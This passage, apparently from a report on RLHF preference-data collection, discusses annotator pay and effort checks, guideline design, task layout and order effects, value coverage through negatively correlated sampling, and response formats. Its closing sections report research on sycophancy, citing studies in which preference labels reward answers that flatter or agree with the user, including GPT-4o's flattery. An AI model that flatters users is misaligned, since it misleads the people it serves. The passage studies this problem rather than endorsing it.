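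If the developer pays a bonus to everyone who matches the expert at least 60% of the time, the half-careless annotator gets it and the careful dissenter doesn't. She scores worse than someone who never reads the answers. If she can guess what the expert thinks, she can earn the bonus by reporting that instead of her own opinion. Entry tests that measure agreement exclude dissenters before they start, and agreement bonuses can discourage those who pass from giving their own opinions.

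Expert checks also take a lot of work. Liu and colleagues used four preference datasets to calculate how many checked comparisons a developer would need in the best possible case. Three of the datasets required between 100 and 500 per annotator to reduce the risk of a wrong verdict to a reasonable level, because most of their comparisons were close calls. The fourth had clearer choices and required far fewer. Checking 100 to 500 comparisons every week would be impractical for an annotator who labels 1,000 a week, and a developer with that much expert time available might as well have the experts do the labelling.

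Checking annotators with repeated comparisons requires no expert, but the developer needs enough repeats to tell careless annotators from careful ones. If an annotator flips a coin on a fifth of her comparisons, and so repeats her choices 86% of the time, she has a 46% chance of passing a test that requires 18 matches out of 20, compared with 92% for a fully careful annotator. If the test requires 91 matches out of 100, her chance falls to 9% and the careful annotator's rises to 97%.

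Repeating comparisons to check annotators' consistency can also mislead. Someone who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent, and someone who pastes every comparison into the same chatbot is nearly so. Annotators might also recognise a comparison and remember what they chose. Unless the interface has a "tie" button, careful annotators who are indifferent between two answers may look careless. A developer could catch some of the other problems by adding comparisons with well-checked factual answers, including some where the longer answer is wrong.

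### Paying for effort

Once the developer can measure effort, it has to decide how to base pay on it. A single bonus for reaching a pass mark is easy to explain, but it gives little incentive to anyone who is almost certain to pass or fail. Pay can instead rise steadily with the repeat rate, so that taking more care always earns more money.

Liu and colleagues prove that, in their model, the developer's loss shrinks faster under steadily rising pay than under a single bonus as the developer checks more comparisons. They measure this loss against an ideal in which the developer can see effort directly. With *n* checks, the loss is roughly proportional to 1/*n* under steadily rising pay and to 1/√(*n* log *n*) under a single bonus. Going from 100 checks to 400 would cut it by about 75% with rising pay and 56% with a single bonus. The proof assumes that annotators dislike risk and that the developer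 knows enough about their costs to predict how they will respond. Real annotators may also look for ways around a pay formula, as the Venezuelan guides show.

### From labels to reward models

Language models trained on noisier preference data performed worse at both summarising and dialogue, according to results from Gao and others (2024) that Liu and colleagues reproduce. Liu and colleagues also cite reports that more than 20% of the labels in many preference datasets are noise, though some of these labels may reflect honest disagreement.

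The fieldwork can't establish how much noise or bias comes from pay, supervision or fear of a ban. Miceli and her co-authors did not train models on the labels they watched people produce, and Gray and Suri were studying the work itself. Their interviews give good reason to think that annotators adapt their answers to keep their jobs, but they don't show how often this happens when people compare AI answers, or whether the effect remains once different annotators' labels are pooled.

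A developer could test this at modest cost by randomly assigning annotators to piece rates or hourly pay, and to checks against an expert's choices or their own earlier ones. All the annotators would judge the same comparisons. The developer would then train a reward model on each group's choices and compare the scores, looking in particular at whether piece rates raised the scores of long answers and whether expert checks widened the score gaps on contested questions.

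## Writing the instructions annotators follow

An annotator asked to choose the better of two answers may not know whether the developer wants her opinion or wants her to apply the developer's rules. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls the first approach descriptive annotation, in which the developer invites personal judgement and treats the labels as a survey of beliefs. In the second, prescriptive annotation, the developer writes one view into the guidelines and asks everyone to apply it, including people who disagree.

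Descriptive annotation suits a developer who wants to learn how opinions differ, for instance on how blunt a medical answer should be. If the developer has already chosen a standard, as when a company must enforce a single hate speech policy across millions of posts, prescriptive annotation is a better fit.

The choice between surveying annotators' opinions and having them apply a rule affects the budget. A developer needs dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item to survey opinion, and Röttger and colleagues mention a project that asked 641 people about only 15 texts. OpenAI had most of its InstructGPT comparisons labeled by one person each, which is far too few for a survey but can be enough for applying a clear rule.

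The meaning of a low agreement rate also depends on whether the instructions ask annotators to apply a rule or give their opinions. Disagreement in applying a rule suggests that somebody misread it or that the developer wrote it badly, while differences of opinion may be what the developer wanted to find out.

### How guidelines change agreement

Röttger and colleagues tested the difference on 200 Twitter posts. They randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20, and each group labelled the posts as hateful or not under different instructions.

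| Question | Guidance | Agreement rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Kappa corrects the agreement rate for chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The correction matters because one of the two labels evidently made up about 80% of the total, and annotators who mostly use the same label will often agree by chance. When annotators choose between two answers, chance agreement is about 50%, so InstructGPT's agreement rate of 72.6% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45.

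Annotators given only a short definition agreed with each other no more than those asked for their opinions, and the two groups didn't differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. The annotators with the short definition seem to have used their own views, even though they were asked about criteria. A developer therefore can't get annotators to apply a policy instead of their own opinions just by wording the question formally.

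The experiment measured labels and did not train a model on them. If comparisons of AI answers behaved the same way, and annotators split in the same proportion on every pair, raising the agreement rate from 73.9% to 93.7% would double the average fitted score gap, from about 1.7 to 3.4, without changing anyone's opinion.

### When annotators answer different questions

If the guidelines leave the annotator's role unclear, some annotators will give their own opinions and others will apply what they take to be the rules. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls the result fragmentation and suggests it partly explains the low agreement rates common in RLHF. One of his examples is OpenAI's instruction to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". An annotator couldn't tell whether to judge harm by company policy, her own standards or her community's.

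Suppose 100 annotators compare answers A and B, and 70 choose B. At least three explanations fit:

- All 100 gave their own opinions. B's fitted lead of ln(70/30), or 0.85, describes those opinions correctly.
- All 100 tried to apply a rule that favours B. Thirty made a mistake, and B's lead should be much larger.
- Sixty applied the rule and chose B, while 40 gave their own opinions, 30 for A and 10 for B. Among those 40, A leads by ln(30/10), or 1.10, although B leads in the pooled data.

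The developer would see the same 70 to 30 split each time and couldn't tell whether to keep it, correct it or separate the two groups. Röttger and colleagues call data like this an "undesirable middle ground" because it is neither a survey of beliefs nor a consistent application of one belief.

Coyne recommends dividing the task into separate questions and wording each to fit the annotator's role. An annotator asked "Which best fits company policy?" applies the developer's view, while one asked whether most people would find an answer offensive reports on other people's views. He would let the company decide on tone, but would treat the right dose of a drug as a question of fact and offensiveness as a question about community standards.

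### Published guidelines compared

OpenAI changed its instructions for InstructGPT annotators as the team worked out what it wanted to measure. Annotators first judged whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but the team dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the answer. It asked narrower questions instead, such as whether an answer denigrated a protected group. The team also switched its priorities from helpfulness in the training data to truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

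Anthropic gave its annotators much lighter guidance in 2022. In a passage Coyne quotes, its researchers wrote that they mostly "let our crowdworkers interpret" helpfulness and harmlessness "as they see fit". They also discussed hard cases with the annotators in a Slack channel, so the researchers' views could still influence the labels.

Much fuller guidelines became public in 2025, when Inc. magazine uncovered a document from Surge AI, a vendor whose contractors help train commercial models such as Anthropic's Claude. Futurism reports that the document was last updated in July 2024 and covers subjects including medical advice, hate speech and violence. It includes rulings on individual requests, such as that a chatbot should refuse to write an essay about gay people all pushing an agenda but may tell a joke about gay people if it isn't insulting.

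Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, a sample from another vendor, mixes the two kinds of annotation. It tells annotators that the developer wants to know which answers people prefer, then says this means providing helpful, accurate and safe answers. An annotator who prefers an unsafe answer would not know which instruction to follow.

Suppose a user asks for a good joke about gay people, and the candidate answers are a mild pun, a polite refusal and a funny joke that relies on a stereotype. The table shows which answer annotators would most likely rank first under each set of guidelines, based only on the guidelines' wording.

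| Guidelines | Likeliest first choice | What the annotator still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, training data | The stereotype joke, if she thinks the user wanted it | What the user wanted |
| OpenAI, final evaluation | The pun | Whether even a mild joke could do harm |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Any of the three | What "helpful" and "harmless" mean |
| Surge, 2024 | The pun | Whether this pun is insulting |
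| Mercor | The stereotype joke or the pun | Whether preference or safety comes first |

OpenAI's training guidelines could therefore teach a reward model to favour a joke that the company's own evaluators would mark down. Surge's ruling also implies that refusing is a mistake here, whereas an annotator following Anthropic's guidance could reasonably prefer the refusal. These are predictions about labels, and the scores of a reward model trained on those labels would also depend on how it generalised from other prompts.

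### Teaching people how to choose

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested whether instructions can change people's choices enough to change the reward learned from them. Their participants compared short paths taken by a delivery van in a simple computer game. The van typically lost a point for each move, gained a point for a coin and earned 50 for reaching its destination.

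The researchers tried to steer people towards one of two rules for judging which path is better. One rule favours the path with the higher score so far. The other favours the path with less regret, meaning the one that comes closer to the best possible play. Suppose the first path collects coins and scores 0, but leaves the van so far from its destination that it can finish with at most 42 points. The second path scores −3 but could still lead to a total of 45, the highest possible from the start. The first path is better under the score-so-far rule, but the second is better under the least-regret rule.

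The researchers tried several ways of influencing participants:

- They displayed each path's score or regret, without telling participants to use it.
- They taught participants one of the rules, with worked examples and feedback on practice comparisons.
- They taught a rule in the van game and then collected choices in a different game, set in space.
- They changed only the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", they asked which path had better immediate outcomes or which reflected better decision-making.

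The table shows how often choices matched each rule, first in a control group and then in the group the researchers tried to influence.

| Method | Score so far | Least regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the numbers | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Teaching the rule | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Teaching it, then changing the game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changing the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

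Showing annotators the numbers and teaching them the intended rule both moved their choices towards that rule. Rewording the question had a smaller effect, and only when the rule was based on the score so far. In a version of the game with an element of chance, rewording did not significantly move choices towards the intended rule, and one wording moved them towards a different rule.

The researchers then fitted a reward function to each group's choices and checked how well a van maximizing that reward would play. In most cases, influencing participants made near-optimal play more common. The clearest exception was teaching the score-so-far rule in the original game, where the learned reward performed poorly. Adding 50 artificial comparisons of a kind missing from the data improved it, so the choice of comparisons was probably at least part of the problem. In the space game, the learned reward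 improved for the least-regret rule even though participants' choices had not moved towards that rule, which is a reason to treat the reward results cautiously.

The samples were also small, with about 40 people per group when the researchers displayed the numbers and nine or ten in the other experiments. Each person made up to 50 choices, and the statistical tests treated each choice as a separate observation, which probably overstates the certainty. The researchers excluded many people for poor comprehension or inattention. In the main teaching experiment, they excluded nine of 19 from the control group but only one of 11 from the least-regret group, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than what they were taught.

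Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the difference between their rules largely disappears when annotators judge single AI answers. Their results show that training can change both people's choices and a reward learned from those choices, but not how large the effect would be for a chatbot's reward model.

### Instructions or personal values

Lambert and colleagues left open whether trained annotators follow their instructions or their own values. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues provide some evidence by asking participants how often they agreed with the rule they had learned. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement averaged 4.2 for the score-so-far rule and 6.3 for the least-regret rule. Participants nevertheless followed each rule about 75% of the time.

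In the space game, participants agreed less with the score-so-far rule but followed it more often, 86% of the time compared with 73% for least regret. They also said it was easier to work out. Ease of use may therefore matter more than agreement, at least in a game where following the rule raises no moral concerns.

The hate speech experiment also suggests that people follow detailed guidelines and rely on their own views when they have little guidance. But even detailed guidelines leave gaps. Röttger and colleagues cite earlier work in which targeted prompts reduced racial bias in hate speech labels without eliminating it. They also mention that Facebook's moderators had 300 pages of guidelines, too many for an annotator with only a few minutes per task to consult properly.

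Some annotators may try to teach the model norms they think it should have. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who believed they were training an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgement to do this. Others may have no settled view to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, analysed two RLHF datasets and found that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

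There is little direct evidence from professional annotators. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, reproduces an account of a GlobalLogic rater who worked on Google's Gemini and described choosing whichever answer best fitted the guidelines. Annotators who could lose work for disagreeing have an extra reason to do the same. Annotators probably follow instructions that are specific and easy to apply, and use their own values where the instructions are not. How much they rely on each when comparing AI answers is unknown, and Coyne lists the effect of instructions among the questions that need empirical study.

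### Consistency and hidden values

Prescriptive guidelines make labels more consistent, so a developer can better predict what the reward model will learn. If the guidelines are published, people can also dispute them, as they can a published constitution.

One objection to such instructions is that developers can present their own values as those of the annotators, which Coyne calls misattribution. A company might say that its model learned from human preferences when the annotators were applying company policy, and so appear less responsible for the model's behaviour than it is. Agreement rates can add to the false impression. Someone who saw only the 93.7% agreement in the hate speech experiment might conclude that nearly everyone shared the same idea of hatefulness, but people asked for their own opinions of the same posts agreed little more than chance would predict.

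This is a good objection to keeping guidelines secret or misdescribing the labels, but a weaker objection to making guidelines detailed. OpenAI's researchers openly said they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences, so it was clear who was responsible. Outsiders learned of Surge's rules only because a magazine uncovered them. Light guidance can also hide a developer's influence, since the developer still chooses the annotators and may answer their questions.

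A developer can answer most of the objection by publishing the guidelines with the data and describing the labels as judgements made under its policy. It may have reason to withhold some safety examples that would help users evade the rules, but that doesn't justify withholding the principles. Publishing the policy would not make it fair to the people it affects, because its fairness depends on who had the authority to write it.

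### Running a pilot

A pilot is a small trial of the guidelines, run before the developer pays for thousands of comparisons. Mercor's *Writing great instructions* recommends that whoever writes the guidelines do a few of the tasks before the full pilot, because inconsistencies often appear almost immediately.

1. **Double-label.** Two annotators independently judge the same 200 comparisons, including some on contested subjects. For each one, they record which guideline they used, if any, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes. They also judge some comparisons again a few days later.
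2. **Sort the disagreements by cause.** Someone who didn't write the guidelines interviews both annotators about each disagreement, without telling them which answer the developer prefers.
3. **Revise the guidelines.** The developer changes only what the causes call for and gives the new version a number, so that it can later separate labels made under different instructions.
4. **Measure again.** New annotators judge new comparisons, because the original ones may remember the earlier discussion. A random half of them use the old guidelines, which shows whether the revision caused any improvement.

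The annotators' records and interviews help to identify the cause of each disagreement.

| What the annotators report or do | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| One corrects her choice on a second look | Carelessness or haste | More time or training |
| Both used the same rule but chose differently | The rule is ambiguous | Rewrite it with examples |
| They used different rules | The rules conflict | State which takes priority |
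| Neither found a relevant rule | The guidelines have a gap | Add a rule, or explicitly ask for personal judgement |
| Both understand the rule, but one thinks it is wrong | Their values differ | For a policy question, apply the rule and record the objection; for an opinion question, keep both choices |
| Their choices keep changing | They have no settled preference | Allow a tie |

Suppose annotators disagree on 60 of 200 comparisons, so they agree on 70%. If 45 of those disagreements come from haste or from ambiguity, conflicting rules or gaps in the instructions, and the other 15 come from different values, a perfect revision of the instructions would raise agreement to 185 of 200, or 92.5%. When the task is to collect opinions, the developer should not try to remove the remaining 15 disagreements.

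Agreement is therefore a poor target in itself. If annotators were told always to choose the shorter answer, they would agree almost perfectly, but the resulting reward model would be useless. The developer has to look at the reasons for disagreement as well as the rate, and should do this before removing inconsistent annotators, who may have been struggling with a badly written rule.

Two hundred comparisons are enough to find common faults but too few to detect a modest improvement. If agreement rises from 70% to 75% between two sets of 200, the margin of error on the difference is about nine percentage points, so the rise could easily be chance. With 1,000 comparisons in each set, the margin falls to about four points. The developer could then also fit a small reward model to each set of labels and score the same answers with both models to see whether the new guidelines changed which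 answers score higher.

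## Designing the comparison task

Annotators apply their guidelines to a set of answers shown in a certain order and screen layout. Survey researchers have spent decades measuring how such details change what people report. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argue in *Position* that labelling is similar enough to answering a survey for many of those findings to apply.

In one model of how people answer questions, a person works out what the question means, recalls relevant information, forms a judgement and fits that judgement to the options on offer. A comparison can go wrong at any of these four steps. An annotator may understand "helpful" differently from the developer, miss a sentence in a long answer, fail to weigh an error against a pleasant tone, or find that neither button matches her view.

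People also settle for an acceptable answer instead of looking for the best one, a shortcut survey researchers call satisficing. Eye-tracking studies show that respondents don't read every option in a tick-all-that-apply list, and other studies found that people tend to skip instructions and definitions, especially when they think they already know the concept. An annotator who is confident she knows what "harmful" means probably won't open a link to the developer's definition, so the definition should appear in the question itself.

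### Layout, order and fatigue

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) measured how much the layout of a labelling task matters. They randomly assigned 917 Americans to five versions of a task that involved marking tweets as hateful, offensive, both or neither. Every version used the same 3,000 tweets and definitions.

| Layout | Marked offensive | Marked hateful |
|---|---|---|
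| One screen, tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hateful first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hatefulness, then all for offensiveness | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensiveness, then all for hatefulness | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Annotators marked the fewest tweets when both labels appeared on the same screen. This is consistent with satisficing, since someone who has ticked one box can easily move on. Kern and colleagues suspect this layout is the most common in practice because it needs the fewest clicks. When annotators went through all their tweets twice, they applied each label less often if it came in the second round, possibly because they were tired.

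The team then trained BERT, a small language model, on the labels from each layout. Models trained on labels from the four split layouts agreed closely with one another about which new tweets were offensive (0.86 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The model trained on one-screen labels agreed less with the others, at 0.68 to 0.75. Layout can therefore affect a trained model as well as its labels, although these models sorted tweets and did not score AI answers.

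Earlier items also affect how annotators score later ones. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, found sequence effects in all three crowdsourced datasets they examined, and a low-quality item could push the next item's score up or down. An annotator quoted in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that after several highly subjective texts in a row, she tended to give the next one a lower subjectivity score than she otherwise might have. In a study by Beck and others, cited by Eckman and colleagues, annotators flagged fewer tweets as hateful or offensive as the task went on, but the study's design couldn't show why.

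What annotators do before the task may also affect their ratings. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), 60 people first completed a step meant to draw on their lived experience, and 44 did not. Average harm ratings were 3.12 with the step and 2.78 without it. Ratings of the same item also varied more with the step, though this could be partly because that group had more raters per item.

Developers can randomise the order of comparisons so that no single order influences everyone, though this doesn't remove these effects. They should also randomise which answer appears first on the screen. Suppose 60% of careful readers prefer answer A to answer B, and 20% of choices go to whichever answer comes first. If A always comes second, it gets 0.8 × 60%, or 48% of the choices, and the reward model learns to score it below B. If A comes first half the time, it gets 58%, and the model learns to score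 it 0.32 above B. That gap is slightly smaller than the 0.41 that careful readers alone would produce, but A still ranks above B.

Follow-up questions can also change the answers people give. Survey respondents who learn that "yes" leads to more questions start to say "no". An annotator who has to explain every "harmful" label may mark fewer responses as harmful, so a developer who wants explanations should ask for one whichever label she chooses.

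### Answers nobody was offered

The options in a poll affect what it seems to show about public opinion. In preference data, language models usually write the options. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) investigated whether those options cover what people want. They describe a survey and the Community Alignment dataset that followed from it.

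They used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey:

- **Traditional versus secular-rational values.** Traditional values emphasise religion, family ties and deference to authority. Secular-rational values emphasise reason and individual choice.
- **Survival versus self-expression values.** Survival values put economic and physical security first and go with low trust in outsiders. Self-expression values emphasise autonomy, tolerance, environmental protection and a say in public decisions.

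Someone choosing a career might be advised to take the job with the steadiest salary (survival) or the one she finds most fulfilling (self-expression).

The polling firm YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, matched to the national population on traits such as age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for help with public speaking, and chose among four answers to each. One was the default answer of Llama 3.3, a model made by Meta, where most of the researchers worked. The researchers picked the other three to represent the two ends of a value dimension and a balanced position. About 70% of the prompts used the Inglehart-Welzel dimensions.

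The researchers scored participants on each dimension by averaging their choices, counting a secular-rational or self-expression choice as 1, a balanced choice as 0.5 and a traditional or survival choice as 0. Differences between countries were small, perhaps because the prompts were about everyday matters, but people within each country differed widely. Building one model per country would therefore not have been enough to serve their preferences.

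The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts. GPT-4o, as judge, compared each answer with the balanced one. In English, almost all the models' scores fell on the secular-rational and self-expression sides of the two dimensions. Only 41% of human scores were at or above the models' lowest scores on both dimensions. Some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi.

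The human scores leave out every choice of Llama's default answer, which Americans chose 61% of the time and Indians 35% of the time. The researchers excluded these choices because the default usually leaned toward secular-rational or self-expression values, which gave participants two options of that kind. But the exclusion also removes many people's preference for an ordinary model answer, so the 41% doesn't mean that 59% of people disliked the models' answers.

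Excluding the default answers also leaves few choices per person. An American who saw 14 prompts on the two dimensions, seven for each, would have only about three choices per dimension. Someone who picked at random among the three non-default answers each time would score exactly at the midpoint only 26% of the time, so part of the apparent variety among people is chance. The models' scores are less noisy because each averages over the full set of prompts. Even with the default answers included, though, many people in every country leaned towards survival values, and scores were evenly spread between traditional and secular-rational values.

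### Why a missing preference can't be learned

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that she is struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that draws on her faith, others a secular one. Suppose a reward model scores each answer as

r = w × t + q

where t is 1 if the answer draws on faith and 0 if it doesn't, w is how much annotators value that, and q covers everything else. In the Bradley-Terry model, only the score gap between two answers matters:

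r_A − r_B = w × (t_A − t_B) + (q_A − q_B)

If both answers are secular, t_A − t_B is 0 and w disappears from the loss. The choices fit equally well whether w is 5 or −5, and having more annotators choose between secular answers would not help determine w. The trained model will still score faith-based answers, but the scores will depend on the base model and on whatever features those answers share with others in the data.

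Developers usually get several answers by asking a model the same question repeatedly, with each attempt independent of the others. Averaged over the models tested, a set of four such answers included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time and at least one survival answer 30% of the time. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are, didn't reliably help, since different words can express the same values.

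Suppose a model gives a traditional answer to any prompt 4% of the time. The chance that at least one of four independent answers is traditional is 1 − 0.96⁴, or 15%. Reaching 60% would take 23 answers, far more than an annotator could compare.

### Negatively correlated sampling

Zhang and colleagues instead make the answers depend on one another, so that including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They call this negatively correlated sampling, and it takes only a change of instruction:

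1. The developer sends the user's prompt to one model and asks it to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values", all in a single reply.
2. The model writes the answers one after another. It can take the earlier answers into account as it writes the later ones, which makes repetition less likely.
3. Software splits the reply into four separate answers. Each has to make sense without the others.
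4. The annotator chooses among them as usual.

This raised the share of answer sets that included an option for people with traditional values from 15% to 60%. For people with survival values, the share rose from 30% to 53%, although the instruction mentioned neither type of value.

Annotators still see only the positions the model generates, and it may express an unfamiliar view so crudely that even people who hold that view reject it. Before the main survey, the researchers ran a smaller study with about 200 people per country in which participants could write the answer they wanted. A developer could let annotators do the same during data collection by adding a "none of these" button and a text box.

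### Training on the wider choice

The team tested whether wider coverage changes what a model can learn. They took prompts from the PRISM conversations and prepared three sets of candidate answers: four independent answers from Llama, the original PRISM answers from 21 models, and negatively correlated answers from Llama. For each of the four values, the GPT-4o judge chose the answer that best expressed it. The team trained two Llama models on these choices, and the same judge compared the trained models' answers with those of the original models.

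The results below are for the smaller Llama model after direct preference optimization. A win rate of 50% means that training made no difference.

| Value to learn | Independent answers, one model | Independent answers, 21 models | Negatively correlated, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
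| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

Asking one model for varied, negatively correlated answers produced better training data than having 21 models answer independently, but the gains depended on the method. Training the larger model by reinforcement learning to be more secular-rational raised its win rate only to 54.6%. When the smaller model was given ten examples of survival choices instead of being trained, its win rate was lower with negatively correlated examples (42.8%) than with the 21 models' answers (49.4%). This contradicts Zhang and colleagues' statement that negatively correlated answers helped with every method and value.

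The judge matched the researchers' own labels about 86% of the time on traditional versus secular-rational values and 78% on survival versus self-expression. The researchers argue that the judge's mistakes matter little here because the experiment tests whether models can learn the judge's preferences, whatever they are. That is a fair defence of the comparison between datasets, but the win rates don't show that people with traditional values would like the new answers. For example, if the judge wrongly treated any mention of family as traditional, a model could win by mentioning family constantly.

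None of the experiments trained a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization makes the same Bradley-Terry assumption as reward models, so reward models probably have the same blind spot, but this is untested. The researchers also acknowledge that two dimensions are better for showing a gap in existing data than for proving that their method fills gaps in general.

### The Community Alignment dataset

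The team then collected 233,319 comparisons, 66% of them in languages other than English, from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. A vendor paid them $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. Annotators picked one of four answers and were instructed to go by their own opinion and ignore what the company might want. They explained their choice in 44% of comparisons, so a developer can sometimes see which quality decided the choice.

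At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, which makes it possible to measure how much they disagreed about the same answers. They probably disagreed less than they would have on contested subjects, because the researchers told the model that drafted the shared prompts to avoid politics, health and human rights, among other topics. Annotators could raise such subjects in prompts they wrote themselves.

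In the first turn of each conversation, three answers came from negatively correlated sampling and the fourth was Llama's default answer. The instruction for the default answer was to keep it short, while the instruction for the other three didn't mention length. Anyone using the data to study values should therefore check whether annotators chose answers for their length instead.

The task's design also affected who took part. Annotators over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call, and everyone had to know some English because the instructions were in English. In India, 69% of the annotators were men. The researchers selected a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but couldn't balance it by education.

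### What each response format records

A choice among four answers shows which one the annotator liked best, but not how strongly she preferred it or whether she liked any of them. Other formats record more information and introduce different kinds of noise.

| Format | What it records | Main source of noise | Lost when reduced to chosen and rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of one answer | The winner | Close calls are nearly coin flips | Nothing, as it recorded no more than this |
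| Strength of preference, such as Anthropic's eight-point scale | The winner and the margin | People differ on what "much better" means | The margin |
| Slider, such as PRISM's 1 to 100 | How good each answer is | People use different parts of the scale, and not always consistently | The margin, and whether both answers were bad |
| Ratings of separate qualities | Which strengths and faults each answer has | An overall impression colours every rating | The reasons for the choice |

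Ignoring how strongly annotators prefer an answer can reverse a result. Suppose 60 annotators slightly prefer answer A and 40 strongly prefer answer B. Counted as plain choices, A leads by ln(60/40), or 0.41. If the developer counts each strong preference as four slight ones, B leads by ln(160/60), or 0.98. The developer chose the weight of four, and applying it to every annotator assumes that they all mean the same thing by "strongly."

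The margin also helps show which labels are reliable. Suppose each of an annotator's slider ratings varies randomly around her true opinion, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If her true ratings of two answers differ by five points, she will put them in the wrong order about 36% of the time. If they differ by 30 points, she will do so only about 2% of the time. Once both pairs are reduced to "chosen" and "rejected", training treats the two labels as equally reliable.

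One advantage of reducing ratings to choices is that it removes the effect of how strictly each annotator scores. If a strict annotator rates two answers 40 and 20 and a generous one rates them 95 and 75, both sets of ratings become a preference for the first answer. Developers can keep this advantage and the original ratings by comparing scores only within each annotator's work.

Some developers worry that annotators will use a "don't know" button to avoid thinking. In an experiment that Eckman and colleagues describe, annotators who had the option used it for fewer than 3% of their labels, and the overall distribution of the other labels stayed the same. In another study, people marked themselves as uncertain most often on the kinds of text that were also hard for the trained model. This evidence is limited and comes from other labelling tasks, but it suggests that adding the button loses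 few labels and can help identify difficult cases.

### Confidence is easier to see than accuracy

An annotator can tell at a glance whether an answer is long, fluent or confident, but checking its facts may take several minutes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested how this difference affects ratings of summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides.

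One group of crowdworkers gave each of 900 texts an overall score from 1 to 5, and another group marked which of ten kinds of error each text contained. The researchers estimated that refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors and misstating information from the request lowered it much less. A developer who collected only overall scores would therefore have a weak measure of the texts' accuracy.

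Rating errors separately helps, but people can't judge each quality in isolation. As a check, the researchers sometimes showed crowdworkers a text that a model had written for a different request. The crowdworkers marked it as irrelevant, but also as more factually wrong and more self-contradictory, although neither depends on the request. Agreement between crowdworkers, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.94 for refusals, which are easy to spot, to 0.64 for factual errors.

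In a further experiment, hidden instructions made models write either assertively or cautiously. The researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each kind of error and compared their findings with the crowdworkers'. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive texts. They judged that cautious texts contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, partly because the cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims.

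Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and overall quality scores. This doesn't establish that confidence raised the scores, since good answers may also sound more confident. They also found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, was more assertive than other models with similar quality scores. They called this finding preliminary, and the models differed in many other ways. The models are now several generations old, but annotators may find it even harder to separate confidence from quality today if errors have become rarer and harder to spot.

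Developers can ask annotators about accuracy separately and give them the time and sources to check it. Answer length is easier to control. Developers can cap it (as PRISM did), pair answers of similar length, or include pairs in which the shorter answer is clearly better.

### Agreement with the user

People may also prefer answers that agree with them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues examined comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train for helpfulness. They described each pair of answers by 23 features and used a regression to estimate each feature's effect on the choice, holding the others constant. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which answer annotators chose. Annotators also favoured truthful answers, so their feedback did not reward agreement alone.

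Later experiments on users fit OpenAI's suspicion that thumbs-up clicks contributed to GPT-4o's flattery. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites studies in which people rated flattering or agreeable answers as higher in quality, put more trust in the models that gave them, and considered those models less biased.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined preference data with a method that accounts for whether the user's claim is valid. It covered Anthropic's comparisons, the Community Alignment dataset and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on pairs of answers. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between datasets. The largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. The paper also cites an analysis of four datasets that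 found slightly more flattery in preferred answers.

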